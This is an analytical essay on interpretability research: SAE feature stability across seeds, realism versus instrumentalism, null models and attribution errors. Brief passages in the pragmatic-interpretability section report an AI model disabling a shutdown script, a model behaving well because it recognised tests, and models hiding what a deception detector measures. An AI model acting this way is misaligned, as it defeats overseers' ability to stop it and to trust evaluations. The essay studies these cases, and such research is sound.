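The share depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. It fell as dictionaries grew and as more entries could be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with the sum penalty had found that over 90% of entries were shared. Some of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from SAE training, which can settle on many different solutions,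 rather than from the network.

To find out which entries are stable, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and counted how often each entry reappeared. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose found, though for a different model and with a looser definition of a match.

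Removing stable entries did considerable damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions, while removing unstable entries barely affected either. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one, to account for unstable entries being active less often. The unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial properties of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

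Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to identify stable entries from a single run. In Pythia 70M, they found that entries with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear in other runs, though they had expected isolated directions to be the stable ones. Crowding alone ranked a stable entry above an unstable one in about 82% of random pairs. Matched entries were active on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches had almost no correlation. This is evidence against the possibility that entries in crowded regions match only because some neighbour passes the 0.7 threshold by luck.

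In their results, stability also depended heavily on the number of active entries per word-piece. About 64% of the dictionary was stable with 64 active entries, 56% with 128, and about 3% with 256. The last figure was so low partly because most entries in that dictionary had become almost inactive.

### Whether more data would settle it

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on between 5 million and 500 million activations from three language models. Reconstruction came close to its final quality with a small fraction of the data, but agreement on individual entries improved much more slowly. For one kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of entries that strictly matched those from the largest run rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million.

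More data therefore helps, but it may not be enough. The same paper proves that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same features if, among other conditions, every best solution has the same features. The theorem assumes this condition, called identifiability. The two compass dictionaries are both best solutions among those with four entries (at least by the measures in the table), so no amount of activation data from those eight points would make SAEs agree on one of them.

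### Assumptions built into the autoencoder

The kind of SAE matters as well as the data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what each kind assumes about how a network arranges concepts. In the standard type (ReLU) and a variant called JumpReLU, each entry is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary. These types work best if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK allows more flexible regions, but it assumes that concepts differ by angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

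Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known concepts. In one test, each concept was a cluster of points on a plane, and no straight line could separate the clusters nearer the centre from the rest. The standard type had an entry with a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, for each cluster that a line could separate, but no entry scored above 0.5 for a cluster near the centre. In another test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of entries for each concept, and described a concept well only when that number exceeded the concept's number of dimensions.

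They also built an SAE that represents activations by their distance from learned landmarks. It scored perfectly on both clusters in the first test, but it relies on its own assumption that distance separates concepts, and they do not claim that it is best for every network. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly contrasts methods that treat concepts as directions with methods that treat them as points. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, the first kind needs directions that together span the circle's plane, while the second places landmarks around the circle. Both can capture the circle, but their lists of entries would differ.

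The artificial data contained definite clusters, and some SAEs missed them, so these results do not imply that SAEs invent whatever they report. But with a real network, nobody knows the arrangement of concepts in advance, so a researcher cannot just choose the SAE whose assumptions are true.

### The realist's atoms

Realists now have a detailed reply. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed list, and that those directions can be identified from the sum. They then prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, the list is unique in the sense that no other list can describe every activation exactly with fewer entries per input, and that any shorter list must use at least twice as many entries for at least one input.

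They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The single word "sidewalktree" would save effort until the person had to describe a tree on its own, which would take a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks are better once the person also sees one without the other.

The theorem does not apply to the compass example, which breaks two of its conditions. North and south cancel out, so a sum does not always determine its parts, and north and east only ever occur together in equal amounts. The theorem requires every combination of features, up to the maximum number per input, to occur in many different proportions, a condition that is hard for real text to meet. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, since it assumes the linear picture that Smith questioned.

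The theory does make predictions, however. If atoms exist, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common, provided the sparsity setting is suitable. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

- About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in all five larger sizes.
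- Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, against at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation.
- Some broad features that disappeared as dictionaries grew came back in the largest ones.

The last result is the most impressive, because the usual account of feature splitting gives no reason to expect it. But embedding models do a different job from the layers inside a chatbot, and 30% of the smaller dictionaries' features did not persist. The theory also allows features to differ between seeds, if the common features are atoms and the rare ones are products of a particular run. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active entries tended to be shared, though with many exceptions.

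### Realism about coarser structure

A realist could stop defending individual unstable features and claim instead that the network really has the spaces they lie in. Gerasimov and colleagues found that single unstable entries rarely reappeared, but that the entries covered much the same region of activation space from run to run. In the compass example, the two dictionaries share no direction but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data with known features confined to a small subspace. SAEs recovered the subspace, but not the original directions within it.

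This artificial case shows that a method can be right about a subspace but arbitrary about its axes. It also shows that a lack of agreement does not prove there is no fact of the matter, since the researchers had put definite directions there.

The evidence favours a moderate realism about the stable entries and some of these subspaces, with two reservations. First, the subspaces are large. The unstable entries effectively used about 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (60%), and any two subspaces of that size must share at least 132 dimensions. Second, coarse claims are easier to reproduce because they are less specific. The whole activation space is the same in every run, and the hypothesis that a state holds the entire sum passed every swap without describing how GPT-2 small adds. A subspace is worth a realist's attention if it is much smaller than the whole space and interventions on it have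 a distinctive effect.

### Features and the meanings of words

Even if features are stable, word meanings might not be composed of them. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers what these dictionaries imply for holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit holism because they place words with similar meanings close together. But if "king" were a sum of features such as masculine, royal and leader, its meaning might come from these features rather than from its closeness to "queen".

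Grindrod argues that features need not be parts of meanings just because SAEs rebuild activations by adding features together. By analogy, if every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten strips, many words could share a strip, and someone could rebuild the words from the strips, but the strips would have no meaning. People can interpret many features, which is better evidence that features are parts of meanings, and Grindrod examines what those interpretable features are like.

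Four features account for most of a small model's activation on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* where the narrator finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". They respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that precede "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the feature for forms of "grow" already contains nearly all of the word's meaning. Other features, such as one for video compression standards, are far too specific to be building blocks. Some dictionaries have 34 million features, many more than the number of words those features would combine to represent.

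Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items just as words are, and that both belong in one network of similarities. This view preserves holism only if the features are countable. But directions form a continuum, so between any two there is a third, and Grindrod doubts that a network of nodes could contain them all. The proposed solution is that most directions have no meaning. For example, we would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems".

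That seems right for salt, but the appeal to intuition is less convincing for colours or sizes, where the points in between do have meanings. Holism also may not need a countable list, since similarity can hold between points on a continuum. If it does need one, the work on random seeds helps somewhat, because entries that return in nearly every run are reasonable candidates for nodes. An unstable subspace looks more like a continuum that each run divides differently. Grindrod declines to rely on the study by Leask and colleagues, describing it as limited to two SAEs, but it used ten in total, from two language models.

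### Whether dictionaries are maps at different scales

The perspectivist's comparison with road maps and street maps holds only if people can translate between dictionaries of different sizes, as they can find a city on a national map. If two dictionaries reconstruct activations perfectly, people can always translate in some way, by rebuilding the activation from the first dictionary and describing it again with the second. Matching an entry in one dictionary to one or a few entries in the other is a harder test.

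| Comparison | How much translates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,536 entries to 768 | 57% of the larger dictionary's entries have a close counterpart | Leask and colleagues |
| From 49,152 directions to 2,304 parts | The parts account for 55% of the variation | Leask and colleagues |
| From about 4,000 entries to all of five larger sizes | About 70% of the smaller dictionaries' features have a match | Peng and colleagues |
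| Same size, different seed, Llama 3 8B | 30% of entries are shared | Paulo and Belrose |

A small map may leave out streets, so the missing entries in the first row are no objection to the map analogy. A more serious problem is that about 30% of the features in the third row are on the small map but have no place on the large one. Researchers have also documented feature absorption, in which an entry for women's names stops covering "Lily" once "Lily" has its own entry. A detailed map, by contrast, would still show Paris as part of France. Leask and colleagues could nevertheless move step by step from 768 entries to 12,288 by adding new entries and swapping related groups. Reconstruction improved on average as they did so, which suggests that the analogy is partly right about size.

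Perspectivism does not fit differences between random seeds. Two runs with different seeds have the same scale, data and design, and choosing a different seed doesn't change the question a researcher is asking. If a perspectivist counted the seed as a standpoint, any accident of training would count as one too, and "correct relative to a standpoint" would mean very little. More plausibly, the axes found in each run are arbitrary for the unstable entries. The assumptions built into each kind of SAE are a better case for perspectivism, because a researcher can state them and ask what the network looks like if they hold.

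### What an instrumentalist could call a wrong dictionary

Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an SAE's features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", which is close to the instrumental view. An instrumentalist who says this still needs a way to judge some dictionaries wrong, because otherwise any dictionary an SAE produced would be acceptable.

One answer is that a feature is wrong for a task if it contributes nothing to the task. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested 512 of the most active entries in a dictionary for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each entry, a program generated a decoy that had similar correlations with the other entries but no connection to the review's sentiment. An entry passed if it was sufficiently more useful than its decoy for predicting sentiment. With a target of at most 10%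 false discoveries, 129 entries passed.

Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but an entry for legal citations should fail a test about film reviews and might pass a different test. The test also measures what an entry predicts, not whether the model uses it. "Real" here means relevant to one task, which fits instrumentalism better than the paper's title.

A dictionary can be wrong for a task because it leaves out something the task requires. The dictionary with 768 entries, for example, is wrong for studying the phrase "make sure". By this standard, every dictionary that Paulo and Belrose trained is wrong for listing all of a model's features, since other runs found interpretable entries that it lacked. An engineer who searched one dictionary for signs of deception and found none would learn little about whether the model can deceive.

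Different purposes can also favour different dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on randomly chosen activations with SAEs trained on activations chosen to be as unlike each other as possible. The random selection gave better reconstructions, but the varied selection gave entries that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons. This is some evidence for the pluralism that Williams and colleagues defend, though it comes from standard tests and not yet from the tasks people ultimately care about.

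An instrumentalist sometimes needs features to reappear across training runs, as a realist wants them to. A dictionary trained on 5 million activations may reconstruct a model's activations adequately even if hardly any of its entries would reappear in a larger run. But someone who reports that a model has a feature for Supreme Court citations expects other researchers to be able to find it, and a dictionary whose entries disappear when the random seed changes is a bad tool for that purpose.

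## Whether a useful explanation must also be accurate

When interpretability researchers cannot have explanations that are both accurate and useful, they have to decide which to aim for. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up pursuing a complete account of how networks work and would judge its research by progress on practical tasks. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued that a complete account was worth betting on.

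### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team proposes that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a proxy task, an objective test of progress that they can run on today's models. The team's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Without needing a full account of how the model recognises tests, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

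The best argument for this approach is that researchers easily fool themselves. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately an SAE of a given sparsity reconstructed activations. Reconstruction improved, but it was unclear how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a probe reading a few SAE entries would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false.

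In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares understanding a network to debugging software. Printing messages as a program runs gives a programmer a few scattered clues, while opening it in a debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, a mechanistic account of a network could separate hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao also argues that understanding will carry over to future models. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until it works doesn't know when the repair will fail, but researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes to a model would break it.

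This second argument identifies a weakness in proxy tasks. The systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so a method's record on today's models is good evidence about them only if the same causes will operate in them. But Gao's evidence that full understanding is achievable is limited. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it trained new, sparser models from scratch to get these circuits, so the circuits do not explain any model already in use. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, and that full understanding may be impossible.

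One reader commented on the post that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. The reader saw little reason to call the goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if it is only to get more reliable answers than current methods provide.

### Whether the pragmatic programme is instrumentalism

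The DeepMind team's investigations depend on finding true explanations, although its language sounds instrumentalist. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team wanted to know whether this was misalignment or had a harmless cause. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

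A false but reassuring explanation would have defeated the purpose of this study. The researchers also tested their explanation as a realist would, by deriving a prediction from it and intervening to check that prediction. They required the explanation to be accurate but not complete, since "it was confused" is compatible with many mechanisms. Their result doesn't show what Gemini would do in other situations where its instructions conflict.

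The Anthropic example also depends on accuracy. The 8% figure is informative only if subtracting the direction made the model less aware of being tested without making it misbehave for some other reason. One way to check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

Pragmatic interpretability is therefore mainly a research strategy. The team accepts understanding itself as a proxy task, for instance when researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and challenge colleagues to discover it. The team also says that more ambitious work might succeed and should continue. A realist could adopt the strategy because they doubt anyone will complete the ambitious programme soon, and an instrumentalist could side with Gao because a debugger is a useful tool. The strategy would become instrumentalism only if the team also claimed that an explanation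 that serves its purpose cannot be faulted for being false.

### Whether more interpretable features are more useful

If accuracy and usefulness always went together, the choice between the two programmes would matter less. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea, that SAEs with more interpretable entries are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well automatic descriptions of the entries predicted when those entries were active. To measure steering, they amplified an entry while the model followed an instruction. A language model then rated the output from 0 to 2, separately, on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three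 ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

They then checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ties aside, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The association was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active entries, and there was no clear association among those with 500 or more.

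Many entries have little effect on a model's output even if they are easy to describe. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the entries that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its top predictions for the next word. Steering scores more than doubled on all three models. On Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. After selection, τ was −0.069 (interval −0.202 to 0.067), so there was no longer a clear association.

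Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features and may even be harmful. Their second calculation does not show this, because it compares interpretability with the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's steering score rather than with the final score. An SAE that steered well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain, so an interpretable SAE could steer best after selection and still weaken the measured association. The interpretability score also doesn't measure faithfulness, because it concerns only when an entry is active, whereas steering depends on what the entry does to later layers.

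Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied those later effects directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed the same entry from Gemma 2 2B's activations in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for possible next words. Few entries had a consistent effect. Entries connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than entries connected with copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt. This is to be expected, because an entry that helps with copying affects whatever word the model is about to copy. "This entry helps the model copy" might be an accurate explanation, but nobody could use the entry to steer the model towards a particular word.

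### Known and unknown concepts

An engineer also wants to know, before using an explanation, whether something simpler would work as well. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons from that year. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE entries from Gemma 2 9B predicted no better than those that used the activations directly, even when the data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. The other comparison, AxBench, used 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether a text contained the concept, detected concepts better than an SAE did. For steering, prompting a model to include a concept and fine-tuning the model both worked better than amplifying an SAE entry.

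Peng and colleagues suggest reasons for both results. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations, so a classifier that relies on it has less information to use. Prompting works well because developers train language models to follow instructions. Prompting can also control a model without any explanation of the network, which makes it an awkward case for anyone who treats control as a sign of understanding.

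In all these tests, the researcher knew the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, and give two examples. In one, researchers used an SAE to find which concepts in news headlines predict reader engagement. In the other, researchers at Anthropic used a related method to find which concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion about where SAEs are useful. But Peng and colleagues fitted their distinction to known results, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

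Accuracy about the network matters in only one of these examples. A concept that predicts readers' engagement is useful even if the network that suggested it doesn't use the concept, because researchers can test it on other headlines. A claim about what a language model represents while writing a poem is wrong if the model doesn't represent it. An SAE can suggest the concept in both cases, but the claim about the language model needs further evidence from the network, such as the result of an intervention.

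Some discoveries about networks have also led to better networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* reports that the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to transformers. It also says that Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method in 2013 to find an image classifier that was among the best of its time. These cases show that studying a network's internals can lead to improvements, but not how often it does, because a list of successes leaves out the discoveries that led to none.

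### How an attribution can mislead

Researchers have studied attribution methods for longer than SAEs and have found several ways in which these methods mislead. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps could still look plausible after a network's weights were randomised. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks sensible whether or not the network has learned anything about birds. In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues published impossibility results which, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, show that no attribution method has all the properties people intuitively want across broad classes of models.

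Two such properties can conflict. Several popular methods score each of an applicant's details so that the scores add up to the network's output for that applicant minus its output for a reference applicant. Suppose a network rates applicants on income alone. It gives 0.3 to an applicant who earns $40,000 and 0.5 to the reference applicant, who earns $60,000. Such a method must then give income a score of −0.2.

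| Income | Rating by network 1 | Rating by network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $45,000 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| $60,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution to income for the first applicant | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The attributions are identical, but earning $5,000 more would raise network 1's rating of the applicant and lower network 2's. The score correctly identifies what accounts for the difference between this applicant and the reference, but it becomes misleading when someone uses it to decide what to change. If the network were known to be linear, the same score would serve both purposes, so the problem arises from using one number for both purposes whatever the network's shape.

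### Plausible findings in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation that attributes a learned concept to it must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual test of statistical significance, but the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests and do not expect these correlations to survive a correction. However, a probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

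The probe was working correctly. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so "awful" produces a recognisable pattern in the activations, and a probe can learn to associate that pattern with negative sentiment. The probe's success does not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored automatically generated descriptions of a sample of the SAEs' entries. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

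In a control condition, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance, which suggests that descriptions of the random networks score well because they reflect regularities in the text. An SAE trained on a random network may therefore describe something real, but the network did not learn it.

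Another measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In random networks, entries tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as would be expected if those layers contained more abstract features. They also mention a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The failure is therefore specific to particular scores, and better measures may avoid it.

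### Randomising the autoencoder

Researchers can also leave the language model intact and randomise part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each entry is, and a decoder, which contains the directions used to rebuild the activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The table compares these SAEs with fully trained ones. The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the other two are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK.

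| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one entry (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success in changing one fact about a city while preserving others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Concept detection hardly distinguishes trained SAEs from partly random ones. There are more than 70,000 entries, so almost any concept will correlate with some of them by chance. The other two tests and the scores for descriptions of entries do show a difference. In the SAE with a random encoder, only about 30% of entries had descriptions that scored above 0.7, whereas the average score for a fully trained SAE was 0.90.

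The most striking results come from a third version, in which the decoder's directions could move only slightly. It scored 0.88 for descriptions and matched or exceeded the trained SAE at changing facts. But each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for one that starts perpendicular to a real feature to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so the directions were not simply random. The near-equal scores are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than they first seem. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how people evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves.

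Their test on artificial data is harder to dispute because they knew the correct features. They built activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered almost every one, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with almost entirely wrong features, although the right kind of SAE can sometimes find the correct ones.

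### What success is evidence for

These results affect the realist's no-miracles argument. The base-rate objection to it concerned how rare accurate explanations are, but the strength of the argument also depends on how often inaccurate ones succeed:

odds of accuracy after the test = odds before the test × *P*(success if accurate) / *P*(success if inaccurate).

Suppose that 20% of the explanations researchers propose are accurate, and that 90% of accurate explanations pass a certain test. If 85% of inaccurate explanations also pass, passing raises the probability that an explanation is accurate only from 20% to 21%. If 10% of inaccurate explanations pass, it raises the probability to 69%. Null models help researchers estimate how often inaccurate explanations pass. Realists can therefore still use the no-miracles argument, but it gives them little support when random networks also pass the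 test.

The choice of null model also determines what a finding means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several that are easy to build, including a network in which only one block of layers is random and a copy of the network saved partway through training. If a probe works equally well when every layer above the word vectors is random, the information it reads was probably available in those vectors. If it works on the fully trained network but not on the partly trained copy, later training probably accounts for the difference. In van Fraassen's terms, each null model supplies the contrast in the question "why does the probe work on this network and not on that one?" This suits the perspectival view, though a realist can accept each answer as a fact about training.

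An instrumentalist doesn't always need a null model. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews can use the probe on random BERT if it is accurate enough, even though that BERT has learned nothing. But someone who wants to change how a network treats sentiment has to know whether the network uses the information the probe detects. A null model can show that the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it does.

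Tests on new cases are just as important. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector which responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. To find that weakness, testers need cases in which the model deceives without saying so, and they are more likely to think of such cases if they know what the detector responds to. If developers optimise a model against the detector, the detector's past record becomes a poor guide to its future performance because, as another reader of Gao's post pointed out, optimising against a signal encourages the model to hide what the signal measures.

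An instrumentalist therefore needs a more accurate explanation the further the intended use goes beyond the cases already tested. If a network will only add three whole numbers from 1 to 10, someone can check all 1,000 inputs and rely on the results without knowing how it adds. A deception detector for future models cannot be checked this way, so confidence in it has to rest partly on an accurate account of what it detects. That account can omit most of the network, as long as it is right about what would make the detector fail.

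## Whether the philosophical views match families of methods

Engineers could build a deception detector from a probe, an SAE feature or a circuit. If each kind of method belonged to one philosophical view, choosing a method would also settle what the detector's output means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* nearly makes such a pairing when it describes mechanistic interpretability as "a type of scientific realism" that searches for the one true algorithm.

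### The matching hypothesis

The matching hypothesis sorts methods by the form of their output. Attribution, surrogate models, probes and steering go with the instrumental view, because they produce things to use. LIME fits a linear formula that nobody expects to find inside the network, and a steering vector changes the network's behaviour. Circuits and feature dictionaries go with the realist view, because they list parts that the network supposedly has. Concept-based and multi-level analysis go with the perspectival view, because the researcher chooses a concept or a level before the analysis starts. In a typical concept-based method, a researcher collects photographs with and without stripes, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them, and measures how much a small move along that direction would change the score for "zebra".

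If the philosophical views matched families of methods, evidence against a view would also be evidence against its methods. For example, the instability of the dictionaries SAEs learn would discredit SAEs for every purpose. Rudin's objection that surrogates are false would be irrelevant, because nobody would have meant them to be true.

A method could "belong" to a view in any of four ways:

1. The method's output makes sense only if the view is true.
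2. Only people who hold the view use the method.
3. The view determines how people evaluate the method.
4. The method's users say that they hold the view.

### Testing each family

For each family of methods, the table gives a typical claim, its interpretation under each view, and a documented use that does not fit the hypothesized match between views and methods.

| Family (expected view) | Usual claim | Realist reading | Instrumental reading | Perspectival reading | Use that crosses the line |
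|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution and surrogates (instrumental) | Debt mattered most | The network's decision depends on debt | The score helps an applicant or auditor decide what to do | Debt mattered compared with a chosen reference applicant | ProPublica's conclusion that COMPAS depends on race |
| Probes (instrumental) | This layer encodes sentiment | The network represents sentiment there | The probe sorts reviews accurately | A linear reader can extract sentiment | Harding's use of a probe in one of her three tests for representation |
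| Steering (instrumental) | This direction controls refusal | The network uses the direction when it decides whether to refuse | Adding the direction changes refusals | It does so at this layer and strength | Claims that a model has a "refusal variable" |
| Concept-based methods (perspectival) | Stripes matter to "zebra" | The network uses a concept of stripes | The concept helps people predict or learn from the network | Stripes matter, as these photographs define them | Teaching chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero |
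| Circuits (realist) | These heads perform the task | The heads are the network's mechanism | The heads are a good place to intervene | They are the mechanism at the level of heads | Improving state space models after the discovery of induction heads |
| Feature dictionaries (realist) | This entry is the feature for bridges | The entry is a unit of the network's computation | The entry sorts text usefully | It is a unit for this dictionary's size and design | Looking for concepts that predict partisanship in speeches |

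A heat map or a surrogate makes sense without the instrumental view. The claim "Debt mattered most" is about how the network's output changes, and it can be false even if Ana finds it helpful. Researchers also seldom evaluate explanations as an instrumentalist would, by whether people make better decisions with them. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. They found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. Only 18% of the papers were about attribution, so these figures describe the field as a whole, but the usual tests of saliency maps fit the same pattern. Researchers randomise the network's weights, alter the highlighted pixels, or remove those pixels and retrain the network. These tests all compare the map with the network, as a realist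 would want.

The best reason to link probes and steering vectors with the instrumental view is that they can be useful without any claim about what a network represents. But realists need them too. Harding's information test uses a probe, and her other two tests require changing activations, as steering does. Many users of these methods also describe their results in realist terms. In *Position*, a separate paper about causal claims, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers who find a vector that reliably shifts a model towards refusal usually conclude that the model has a variable for refusal. The vector might instead mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. For probes, they cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, which found that how easily a probe could read a property was not correlated with the property's importance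 to the model's task.

Concept-based methods fit the perspectival view more closely, because the result depends on the examples that define the concept. Suppose a feature separates honest statements from dishonest ones, but the honest examples are also more formal. The feature then matches honesty and formality equally well. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label applies to a feature together with a set of contrasting examples, and not to the feature alone. A realist can accept this as a point about evidence and ask to test the feature on informal honest statements and formal dishonest ones. If it tracks honesty there too, there is less reason to think the label depends on the contrast. Instrumentalists can also use concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in 2023 that chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts drawn from AlphaZero, which matters to a chess coach even if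 AlphaZero organises its knowledge differently.

Circuits fit realism better than the other families of methods do. Anyone who uses an account of induction heads to plan an experiment relies on each component roughly playing the role the account gives it. But an instrumentalist can rely on this too, without believing that the circuit is the only one that produces the behaviour. Circuit researchers are also not all realists. Méloux and colleagues, who searched small networks exhaustively for circuits, align themselves with the pragmatists.

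### Sparse autoencoders as search or suggestion

Someone who treats an SAE as a search for a network's true units expects each entry to correspond to something the network computes with. In the use Peng and colleagues recommend, an SAE only suggests hypotheses. Another of their examples is an SAE trained on Congressional speeches, with entries such as "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", "tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn". Researchers can check which entries predict a speaker's party and then test those concepts on other speeches.

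As with the headlines, the hypothesis can succeed even if the model that turned the speeches into vectors doesn't use the concept, so interpreting the SAE's output doesn't require realism.

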